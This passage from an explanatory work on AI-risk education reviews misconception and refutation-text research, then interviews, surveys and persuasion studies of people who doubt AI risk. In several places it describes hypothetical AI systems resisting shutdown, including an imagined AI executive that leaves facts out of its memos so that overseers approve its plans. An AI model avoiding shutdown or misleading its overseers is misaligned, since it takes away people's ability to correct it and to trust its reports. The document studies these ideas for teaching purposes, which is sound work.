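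Few other scans are available to settle the matter. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of MRI Neuroimaging for Education Research*, searched education journals from 2000 to 2019 and found 25 studies, only one of them on learning physics. (Neuroscience journals have published others.)

The timing results may also arise because people learn counterintuitive facts less thoroughly, and so take longer to recall them even when no old idea interferes. Scientific American reports the reply that students with the best overall scores in the 2012 study were especially slow on clashing statements, when better learning should have made them quick. However, this reply isn't decisive, because careful people tend both to score well and to slow down at anything that looks like a trick question.

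A better check is to measure people's inhibitory control separately. Brookman-Byrne, Mareschal and colleagues (2018) did this with 90 pupils aged 11 to 15 in *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*. In one task, pupils had to respond to one feature of a display and ignore a more striking, conflicting one. Those who did this well were also more accurate on counterintuitive science and maths problems, even after the researchers allowed for age, general ability and performance on ordinary problems. This supports the idea of suppression, but it is only a correlation, and several earlier studies of pupils around the same age found no link between inhibitory control and science performance. In another task, pupils had to stop themselves pressing a key. Those who were good at this took longer over counterintuitive problems, so a delay can also be a sign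 of restraint.

In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) tried to remove the delay by teaching. They gave 138 undergraduates a seven-minute tutorial on either living things or matter, which explained the science and corrected common misconceptions. Students were 10 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements, such as "bacteria need nutrients", than on intuitive ones before the tutorial, and 4 points less accurate afterwards. The extra time they took on counterintuitive statements shrank slightly, but it shrank just as much in the subject they had not been taught, which suggests that practice was responsible. Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching helps people choose the scientific answer without removing the competition from the intuitive one. But seven minutes may be too short for students to learn to recall a new idea quickly,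 so weaker learning could still explain part of the delay.

Old ideas probably do survive in many people, since similar results turn up in children, students and scientists, and in subjects as different as astronomy and fractions. How they survive is much less certain. The results are also averages over hundreds of answers, so a teacher can't tell from one long pause whether a particular student still has the old idea.

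### An error that physics lessons may spread

People can also come away from lessons with a new misconception. Potvin and colleagues tested 953 people, from primary school pupils to university physics teachers, on how objects fall. Participants saw pairs of objects about to be dropped from a 100-storey building, either on Earth or on an airless Moon, and said which would land first or whether they would land together. Each person answered 60 of these problems under time pressure.

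The familiar misconception that heavier objects always fall faster declined with schooling. On Moon problems, people with more training did better, and the college physics teachers got almost everything right. But the belief that all objects land together whatever the conditions became more common with schooling. Objects do land together on the Moon, but not always in air. If an ordinary tennis ball and one filled with metal are dropped from a tall building on Earth, the metal-filled ball lands first because air resistance slows it less.

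On problems in air, secondary and college physics teachers scored close to 33%, the score expected from guessing among three answers. The least trained participants did better. University physics teachers avoided the mistake, but there were only nine of them. The comparison is also weaker because Potvin and colleagues tested different people at each stage rather than following the same ones, recruited them in different ways, and hurried them. The secondary and college teachers might have done much better with pencil and paper.

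A delay in answering correctly may show that a second idea is competing with the right answer, but it doesn't show that the idea dates from childhood. "Everything lands together" most likely came from physics lessons, yet it delayed correct answers by more than 300 milliseconds among people who had taken a physics course, and by more than 500 among the university teachers. "Heavier falls faster", which usually does date from childhood, caused no measurable delay except in the youngest group. Potvin and colleagues think this may be partly because the old idea gives the right answer to many of the problems they set.

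Researchers have made the same mistake as the teachers. Potvin and colleagues found that a diagnostic test published in 1983 included a question about a 5-pound ball and a 50-pound ball of equal size dropped from a roof. The answer counted as correct was "at the same time", so anyone who rightly said that the heavier ball would land sooner was marked wrong.

A teacher of the misalignment argument could cause a similar error. Colin, the lift repairer, might learn that an AI system doesn't need feelings to have a reason to stay switched on, and conclude that every capable system will resist being switched off. He would have forgotten the thermostat end of Grace's spectrum and applied a rule where its conditions don't hold, as the physics teachers did with the Moon's rule in air.

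### Refutation texts

An ordinary textbook passage explains the correct idea and leaves readers to notice that it conflicts with their own. A refutation text states the misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct idea. According to *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*, a refutation text works best when it gives readers enough support for the new idea, such as an account of causes. *Debunking myths in medical education* warns that "telling students how it is" will not reorganise what they know. Students also need to examine their mistaken idea and contrast it with the correct one.

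On average, refutation texts work better than other texts. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) combined 44 comparisons covering 3,869 people and found an advantage of 0.41 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text scored higher than about 66% of the people who read something else. A larger analysis, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (2025), also found a consistent advantage. It looked for circumstances that made the texts work better or worse and found none, which is encouraging but gives teachers little help in deciding when to use them.

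The gain can be short-lived. *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students* describes an experiment in which refutation texts corrected working teachers' misconceptions about education, but the effects had all disappeared within a month. Even in the short run, the texts had not changed the teachers' intention to use methods based on those misconceptions. This was one experiment with experienced professionals, who had met these misconceptions throughout their working lives, so other gains may last longer. Still, it shows that a test given right after the reading can be misleading.

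*Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* found that medical students who read refutation texts about the heart and circulation did not do significantly better than those who read standard texts. This differs from a backfire, in which readers move towards the misconception. The researchers worked in an ordinary seminar and could ask only a few questions, so they might have missed a small benefit.

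Refutation texts are useful outside the natural sciences too. *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions* describes a digital lesson of under 15 minutes for psychology students who had already taken a statistics course. A p-value is the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect, and students often mistake it for the probability that there is no effect. Misreading the misalignment argument is more like this mistake than like one about falling balls, because the students have misunderstood what a claim means. Someone can learn to read a p-value correctly and still think that scientists rely on it too much.

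If old ideas survive, a teacher should aim to have students use the new one when it is needed. In *The coexistence claim and its possible implications for success in teaching* (2017), Patrice Potvin urges teachers to "stop the war on misconceptions" and to pay more attention to whether learning lasts. Shtulman and Young suggest telling students that the old and new ideas will continue to conflict. Nadia's teacher could tell her that "it's only a machine" will keep sounding right to her, then give her a new case a month later.

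### The same form for physics and for AI

Here is a short refutation text on falling objects:

> Many people wrongly think that heavy objects always fall faster than light ones. Without air, a hammer and a feather land together, as an astronaut showed on the Moon in 1971. Gravity pulls harder on the hammer, but the hammer also needs more force to speed it up, and the two effects cancel out. In air, the heavier of two balls of the same size does land first, because air resistance slows it less.

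The last sentence guards against the mistake that the physics teachers made. A text for Colin could take the same form:

> Many people think that a dangerous AI would have to be evil or conscious. This misreads the misalignment argument, which assumes neither. The argument is about a system that is good at pursuing a goal its makers did not intend. A navigation app can send lorries through a quiet village without wishing anyone harm, because it picks the fastest route. A much more capable system could do much more damage without malice. It could also have a reason to avoid being switched off, since that would keep it from finishing its task. None of this shows that anyone will build such a system, or that people would fail to stop it.

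The first text corrects a belief about falling objects, which anyone with a vacuum chamber can test, while the second corrects a belief about what an argument assumes, which a reader can check against the argument's five steps. A philosopher might hold that only a conscious being could plan well enough to outwit all of humanity. That would be an objection to the argument rather than a misreading of it, and the second text doesn't refute it.

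The form would be easy to misuse. "Many people think we could switch off a dangerous AI. That is wrong" has the same structure but presents a disputed forecast as settled fact. Ingrid, the economist, would be right to object. Readers who know less might accept the correction because it sounds like a science lesson.

### Questions with an answer key

All these experiments depend on the researchers knowing which answers are right, and the 1983 test shows what happens when they don't. Nobody has an answer key for the future of AI. A teacher can, however, mark a question about what the argument claims:

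- "According to the misalignment argument, must an AI system have feelings before it has a reason to avoid being switched off?" The answer is no.
- "Will AI systems cause a catastrophe?" No teacher can mark this one, however much the newcomer has read.

Timing the answers wouldn't solve the problem. If Colin takes a second longer to judge "AI could cause human extinction" than "AI could cause job losses", he may be hesitating because the extinction claim is doubtful and he is thinking about it. By contrast, when an undergraduate hesitates over a statement about the sun and the Earth, researchers can at least say which of the two competing ideas is false.

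People learn about falling objects by handling things from infancy, but much of what they believe about AI probably comes from films, the news and a few years of using chatbots. Their beliefs about AI could therefore be easier to change, or harder if they keep seeing the same films and headlines. None of these experiments tested beliefs about AI, so the 0.41 advantage can't be used to predict how well Colin's text would work.

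The methods for checking comprehension transfer better to teaching about AI risk. A teacher could ask Colin why a program that manages a city's water supply might have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and why a simple program would not, then ask again a month later. The teacher should not change his mark if he adds that he still expects people to stay in control.

Tomás, who expects AI to take revenge, should take the same test, and he would get the question about feelings wrong. A good refutation text might correct that mistake and end his worry about revenge, but leave him just as worried overall.

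## Interviews and surveys of people who doubt AI risk

Colin, Ingrid and Nadia are invented, but real people have said much the same things to interviewers and pollsters. In 2022 and 2023, three projects collected reasons for doubt from AI researchers, from members of a movement in which concern about AI is common, and from the American public. The answers include plain misreadings, serious objections and many remarks that could be either.

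### Ninety-seven AI researchers

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it had no special appeal for people who were already worried. But few people replied, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

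Gates asked the researchers to imagine an AI chief executive that is told to maximise profit and notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If people must approve its plans from a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever might make them say no. Gates then put two arguments to the researchers. The first, close to step 1, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, close to step 3, was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off, and that this is also dangerous.

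For each argument, 55 of the 97 people called it valid at some point in the conversation. But 58 called the first argument invalid at some point, so at least 16 said both within the hour. They may have changed their minds, or accepted the reasoning but doubted the danger. A survey with a single yes-or-no question would have recorded only one of their answers.

Researchers who rejected the first argument often said that engineers would solve the problem as part of their normal work, or that testing would catch it. Some pointed out that people don't share one another's goals perfectly either. The most common objections to the second argument were that nobody would give a system such an objective, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen researchers were more worried about people misusing AI.

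Most of these are forecasts about what engineers will do, and they may be right. "Nobody would give it such an objective" is harder to classify. A researcher who says this may think designers need only leave out the wish to survive, which is Nadia's mistake. Gates's imaginary executive had no survival instinct, but an ordinary instruction to make money gave it a reason to avoid shutdown. Another researcher may understand this problem and expect engineers to solve it by finding objectives that don't reward avoiding shutdown.

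These counts are approximate, because one person who had not done the interviews sorted most of the answers, and Gates did not check them all. Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers who answered a follow-up said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, and AI changed rapidly in 2022, so something other than the interview may have caused some of the change in beliefs.

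### Sceptics who already knew the argument

Effective altruists (EAs) try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of them rank AI among the world's most important problems. Sceptics among them have usually heard the misalignment argument many times. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller 2022) describes interviews with 22 such sceptics. Nine in ten had spent at least ten hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent a hundred hours or more. The invitation asked for people who thought the risk was small and the concern overblown, so the interviews show what such people think but not how common they are.

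One interviewee listed what they would have to believe before worrying. There must be a point after which people can no longer prevent their own destruction. People must not have passed that point already, and they must be unable to detect it until they do. Finally, there must be something they can do today to make reaching it less likely, and they must be able to work out what that is. The interviewee did not believe all of this. Someone could accept all five steps of the misalignment argument but reject the final condition, and so think the danger is real but see little point in working on it.

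Another interviewee compared the world to the weather, which forecasters can predict a few days ahead but not much further, however clever they are. The interviewee argued that a superintelligent system would face the same limit, so its intelligence might not give it much control. This is a fair challenge to step 4, although a system can gain power without long-range forecasts, as many people have.

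The sceptics also contradicted one another. Some thought alignment would be easy because designers could simply forbid a system to gather resources, while others thought it impossible because people's goals conflict and keep changing. Trötzmüller, who believed the risk was substantial both before and after the interviews, found some of the arguments well reasoned but thought others had convincing answers that the interviewees had never come across.

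### What members of the public wrote

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it. Later that year Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans on an online survey platform whether they agreed with the statement and why. Its researchers then sorted the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

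| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it, for example because it has no feelings | 5.0% |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no body | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing with the statement was that other threats were more serious, which is not a claim about how AI works. The statement invited a comparison with nuclear war, and many people replied that AI was not as bad. Others named climate change, which the statement had left out. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might still support action on AI. They had rejected a ranking of risks, and the misalignment argument doesn't include one.

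Misreadings are most likely in the rows about control, capability and bodies, which add up to about 14% at most. Some people who mentioned control expected governments to regulate AI, which is a forecast rather than a misreading. So the written reasons give little support to the idea that most people who disagreed had misread the argument. They don't rule it out either, because a person who writes only that AI will not cause extinction has not explained why.

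Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know their real reasons and may make up plausible ones when asked. Someone who writes that computers have no emotions might disagree just as firmly after learning that the argument for AI risk doesn't assume they do.

Five objections recur in these interviews and comments. Each can be a misreading or a sound objection, depending on what the speaker means.

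### "It would have to be evil or conscious"

One Rethink Priorities respondent thought AI had no reason to take over because it doesn't "experience actual emotion". This is Colin's misreading, and it is wrong because none of the five steps requires AI to have malice or feelings.

An interviewee who was an effective altruist made a related argument, that evolution gave living things a reason to keep going and computers have nothing of the kind. If the interviewee meant that a machine can't have a reason to continue without a survival instinct, this is the same misreading. But they may have meant that future systems will stay near the thermostat end of Grace's spectrum, which would be a sound objection to step 3.

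Other interviewees assumed the opposite about AI's character, that a superintelligent system would be wise enough to value human life. The standard reply is the orthogonality thesis. One interviewee gave a better reason for the same hope, that AI will absorb human morals because it learns from material people produced. This is close to Grace's point about faces.

### "It's only a tool"

Several respondents wrote that AI does only what its programmers tell it to. They overlooked step 1, since developers train modern systems rather than write out their behaviour. One respondent argued that companies must have full control because their chatbots filter out illegal and sexual content. A filter can block known kinds of output, but it doesn't show what goal, if any, the system has.

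People who see AI as a tool may be making a category error of the kind Chi describes. They may also be predicting what people will choose to build, which is much harder to dismiss. One effective altruist could not see why anybody would let the same AI both devise a solution and carry it out. They thought a person would always check the plan first, and perhaps use a different machine to implement it. A system that can only make proposals, with several people checking them, would indeed be safer than one that acts on its own.

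The prediction has not held up well since 2022. Companies now sell AI agents that plan, write, test and correct software. People can still insist on checking important decisions, but they may stop because not checking is more convenient. Whether they do depends on business and law as much as on AI.

### "We can switch it off"

A respondent who admitted to not fully understanding AI asked why people couldn't simply shut off the computer running the dangerous system. This is a good question, and step 3 of the argument answers it. The misreading is to assume that people will think about the off switch but the AI won't.

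One interviewee, an effective altruist who had considered both sides of the shutdown argument, agreed that an AI system could carry out a plan with many steps, but denied that avoiding shutdown could be one of them in anything like the systems of 2022. The interviewee reasoned that if engineers stop a training run and don't count it, the program never gets a low score for being switched off, so training doesn't teach it to avoid shutdown.

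This point is sound for a program that learns only by trial and error at one task. It applies less to a system that has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many accounts of people being stopped before they could finish something. Such a system could work out that being shut down would prevent it from completing a task, even if its training had never penalised it for being shut down. Whether it would act on that conclusion depends on what else its training rewarded.

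### "That's about chatbots"

Some people judge warnings about future AI systems by the AI on their phones. One respondent's reason was, roughly, that they couldn't even get Siri to reliably dictate their text messages. Another said that AI was just taking information and rewriting it. Both were describing the AI of 2023, but the misalignment argument concerns far more capable systems. The same misreading can also frighten people, for instance if they think current chatbots are about to kill them.

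The sound objection is that today's methods may never lead to AI with broad human-like abilities. An effective altruist argued that programs like GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, capture statistical patterns, but that intelligence also needs something else. Because nobody knows what that is, they argued, success with statistical patterns is no sign of progress toward finding it. Among the researchers Gates interviewed, those who thought such AI would never arrive most often said that they couldn't see it coming from current progress.

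If they are right, the five steps could still apply to some later kind of machine. But nobody could say when it would arrive, and safety research on today's chatbots might be of little use for it. When someone says "chatbots", a teacher also needs to ask which ones they have used, because the systems of 2026 can do much that GPT-3 could not.

### "It's too far away"

None of the five steps includes a date, so someone who expects very capable AI in 2150 can accept them all. It is a misreading to think that a slow arrival would refute them. Rethink Priorities noticed that many respondents went straight from "AI can't do this yet" to "we needn't worry now" without explaining why there would be time to deal with the risk later.

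A related, sound objection is about priorities. One effective altruist did not expect human-level AI within 50 years and therefore thought nuclear and biological weapons should get more money. When asked to suppose it would come in 20 years, the same person said people should put a lot of effort into safety even if they were unlikely to succeed. This reasoning is reasonable, and its conclusion depends on a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

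Most of the recorded forecasts are now several years old. Among researchers in Gates's study who in 2022 expected AI with broad human-like abilities to arrive eventually, 32% said it would take less than 50 years and 40% said 50 to 200 years. Some gave more than one answer. Trötzmüller interviewed a translator who had heard for decades that machines were about to take over the job, but who still had to correct their mistakes.

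The evidence has changed a good deal since then, and Siri's failure to take dictation is no longer a good reason to think AI is far off. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can do by how long each would take a skilled person. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, METR updated the chart with much longer tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

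There are better reasons for doubt. METR's tasks mostly involve software and have answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America also describes two tests that required judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts of this kind with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI doing real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, task lengths estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take only about 20 months at one doubling every four months. But Naam also found that task lengths inside OpenAI were growing much more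 slowly than forecast, so the gap was widening.

"Too far away" is therefore still a possible view in December 2026, but anyone who holds it has to explain why rapid progress on checkable tasks will not carry over to other tasks.

### A survey of 111 AI experts

Severin Field, a research fellow on a Cambridge AI safety programme, tried to find out what distinguishes experts who worry from experts who don't. Field took the nine most common objections and beliefs from 42 of Gates's interviews, turned them into statements, and asked people how far they agreed. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports the results. ("P(doom)" is a person's own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.)

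Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two thirds were academics. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer.

Some of the catalogue's objections were common among these experts. 35% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, 37% that future systems will be tools without goals of their own, and 42% that human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined human-level AI as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it.

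The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool were also more likely to think that we could switch it off and that others were overstating the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this cluster "AI as a controllable tool". In the other, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

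These are clusters of answers rather than two separate groups of people. Since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone may think that the danger deserves serious work and also that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate.

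Field also asked how well people knew various terms. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Among the academics, 70% knew no more than the name. But people can have the idea without knowing the name. Of these experts, 43% knew no more than the name of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook term for a method that many of them probably use at work.

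People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. Familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers (the square of the correlation). A correlation of this size is usually considered weak, though Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong in the paper's conclusion.

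The difference looks larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among experts who knew the term fairly well or well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But only 23% of the sample, or about 25 people, knew the term that well, so the 15% is about four people.

Field also asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and two of them each named roughly what the other side believes. One named the belief that AI can be turned off if it behaves badly, and the other named the belief that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans.

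### Four readings and no clear effect

Partway through the survey, each person read one of four short excerpts, assigned at random. One, by the AI researcher and textbook author Stuart Russell, explained the alignment problem. Another came from an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is largely about technologies other than AI. The third was a dramatic account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the last was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. People rated the nine statements before and after reading.

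Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the dramatic account changed opinions no more than the magazine article did. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, although this difference was also small.

Field suggests that the experts held settled outlooks and may have been defensive. But only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each excerpt, so the experiment was probably too small to detect anything but a fairly large effect. The excerpts also took less than five minutes to read. The result shows only that a few pages didn't produce a dramatic change in people who work on AI.

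### Does doubt come from not knowing the argument?

Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. If so, explaining the ideas would remove much of the scepticism. But the same correlation between familiarity and concern would appear if people became worried first and then read about the subject and learned its terms.

Some evidence suggests that concerned people seek out the material. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event, surveyed before anyone had spoken, put the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 on a similar question gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The questions and dates differed, but people who already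 thought the danger was high seem to have been much more likely to attend.

Field's recruitment could also have produced some of the correlation. Some participants came from a fellowship for AI safety researchers, who know the terms from their jobs and very probably took those jobs because they were concerned. They made up less than a tenth of the sample, but they gave extreme answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that we can always turn AI off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics. A few such people can create a weak correlation in a sample of 111 even if familiarity makes no difference to anyone else.

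Gates's interviews are a useful check because the researchers heard the argument during the conversation. Of the 55 who at some point called the first argument valid, more than half had never heard of AI alignment. Those who had heard of it were only somewhat more likely to accept the argument. Evidently, researchers could find the argument persuasive without knowing the field, at least when a friendly interviewer explained it.

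Some effective altruists still had doubts after spending a hundred hours on the subject, so unfamiliarity can't explain their doubts. It also doesn't fit the disagreements among guests on a science and technology podcast, which Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) analyzed in *Why They Disagree*. They used language models to break the guests' statements into premises, then looked for where the optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims, and seldom over current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

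Podcast guests are not newcomers, and people who disagree about causes can still be misreading the arguments. Koçak and colleagues did not judge whether any premise was true, but their results show that people can know a good deal about AI and still disagree about the risk.

Unfamiliarity probably accounts for some doubt, since people such as Nadia reject an argument that nobody has made. Field's survey can't show how much, because it measured knowledge and opinion at the same time. To find out, researchers would have to teach the idea to randomly chosen people and not to others, then check whether those taught had both understood it and become more concerned.

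### Denial, self-interest and other motives

People worried about AI often attribute doubt about its risks to what the doubters want to be true. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, lists several such explanations in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*: people tend to assume that life will carry on as normal, even in the middle of a disaster; they dislike thinking about death; they want to believe that sensible people are in charge; and they find it more comfortable to decide that the scientists are after money or attention than that they are right.

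Pride may also lead AI researchers to dismiss the risk. PauseAI quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who came to the issue late and wondered why he hadn't thought about it before. He said that "your ego and feeling good about what you do" get in the way of admitting that decades of work might be dangerous. This is better evidence than most remarks about other people's motives because Bengio was describing himself, but his suggestion that the same is true of his colleagues is a guess.

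*5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates motives of this kind with invented characters. A manager at a technology company can't let himself think that the product paying for his daughter's education is a threat. A young researcher plans to talk about extinction at a conference, hears two confident speakers dismiss it, and skips her slides. Unlike the manager, she starts out worried and hides it. Social pressure may therefore make concern look rarer than it is, as well as reducing it. The writer adds that there are also rational arguments for dismissing the risk.

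Doubters explain concern about AI risk in much the same way. Trötzmüller's interviewees said that people gain status by working on a problem that might end the world, and that AI researchers stand to benefit when they ask a charitable movement to fund AI research. One interviewee thought that people who study AI risk all day might be like medical students who come to believe they have the diseases in their textbooks.

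Both sides may be right about some people's motives, but a motive doesn't refute an argument. Suppose the manager says that testing will reveal any dangerous goal before his company releases a system, and he says so because he wants to keep his job. He could still be right, and only evidence about testing can settle whether he is. PauseAI also assumes that the danger is real and then asks why people don't see it, so its account doesn't help anyone decide whether the danger is real.

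Motives matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded an AI education company, has an obvious interest in AI's success. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction. A newcomer would be sensible not to rely solely on his word, or on that of a safety researcher whose salary depends on the problem. But Ng also gives reasons that anyone can examine, such as the long history of panics over new technology, including a fear that lifts would cause brain fever. He doesn't seem to be in denial either, since he wrote that he felt obliged to keep an open mind and was arranging to talk to people who thought the risk was real.

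More than half of Gates's interviewees accepted each argument at some point, and in Field's survey even respondents working in industry tended to agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These results suggest that neither pride nor income largely determines what people believe about AI risk, because if either did, few AI researchers would take it seriously. However, both groups were volunteers, and the most defensive researchers may not have replied to the invitation.

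## Studies that gave people the argument and measured the change

Researchers have tested whether doubters only need a better explanation by giving them one and measuring what changed. The exposures ranged from a short text to 80 hours of reading and debate. Most researchers asked participants for their p(doom) before and afterwards, so they learned a fair amount about how those estimates changed but very little about whether participants understood the arguments.

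### A short text

In 2024, AI Impacts showed arguments for AI risk to about 570 Americans in four polls, reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

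In the first poll, a list of counterarguments followed each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. AI Impacts then tried leaving out the counterarguments. In the largest poll, which had 500 participants and no counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

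A sign test gives a rough idea of how firm these results are. It ignores everyone who didn't move and calculates how often the rest would split at least this unevenly if each person were equally likely to move up or down. In the first poll, 21 people moved down and 7 moved up. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, so the fall was probably not chance. In the large poll, about 100 people (20%) moved up and 75 (15%) moved down. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 13% because AI Impacts rounded the percentages. Researchers usually want less than 5%. The poll of 500 people is therefore weaker evidence of a rise than the poll of 40 is of a fall.

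The evidence for a difference between the two polls is stronger than the evidence for the rise. Among people whose answers changed, 25% went up in the first poll and about 57% in the large one, a gap that would occur by chance well under 1% of the time. But AI Impacts did not assign people to the polls at random, so something other than the counterarguments may have differed between them.

### The argument about music

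One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about AI contributing substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, but it ranked third from the bottom at raising their estimates.

Some people may have meant that it was a good argument for its actual claim, that AI will change music. Others may have been polite or may not have read it closely. A high rating is poor evidence that someone has followed an argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

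The rankings of the other arguments are also uncertain, because dividing 500 people among eleven arguments left about 45 for each, of whom only about 16 changed their estimate. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people acquiring catastrophic tools, raised estimates most. Arguments about new agents with bad goals, which include the misalignment argument, came next. The samples are too small to confirm this order, but Chi's theory of categories would predict it, because a newcomer can imagine people misusing a tool without first imagining a machine that pursues goals.

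An appeal to expert opinion did worst, which surprised AI Impacts because public warnings rely on it heavily. The wording probably explains much of this. The text gave 5% as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but half the participants had started at 11% or more. Someone who started at 20% and read that experts say 5% had a good reason to lower their estimate. Some participants may have done so because they trusted the experts, so the result doesn't show that people ignore expert opinion.

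The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People with sliders changed their estimates more, both up and down, presumably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Those with buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. AI Impacts converted each range to a single number using something like its geometric mean. For 5–25% that is about 11%, while the midpoint is 15%, and this difference of about 4 points is larger than the average gain of 1.3 points.

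### Objections with and without answers

Older research on persuasion may explain the fall in the first poll. A one-sided message gives only the case for its conclusion, while a two-sided message also mentions objections. In 1999 Daniel O'Keefe, who studies communication at Northwestern University, pooled the experiments comparing the two and found that the persuasiveness of a two-sided message depended on whether it answered the objections it raised.

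*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports that in 42 studies, two-sided messages that answered the objections were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05. Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that the better message persuaded about 54% of its readers and the other 46%. *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* found the same ranking of the three message types, as did *Testing a model of message sidedness*, an experiment with 17 different messages.

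AI Impacts had listed counterarguments without answering them, the kind of message that did worst. Its result was therefore in the expected direction, but larger than expected. A correlation of −0.05 would hardly show up among 40 people, let alone produce three falls for every rise. Perhaps the objections were new to most participants, or unusually good. The first poll may also have exaggerated the effect, as small studies often do.

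A teacher also can't rely on answering objections to persuade a particular class. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 30 choices in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. For each choice, they calculated the range in which the next experiment's result would probably fall. For two-sided messages, including both those that answer objections and those that only mention them, the average effect was almost exactly zero and the range ran from −0.28 to 0.27. The range included both positive and negative results for 28 of the 30 choices, so the option that works better on average will sometimes work worse.

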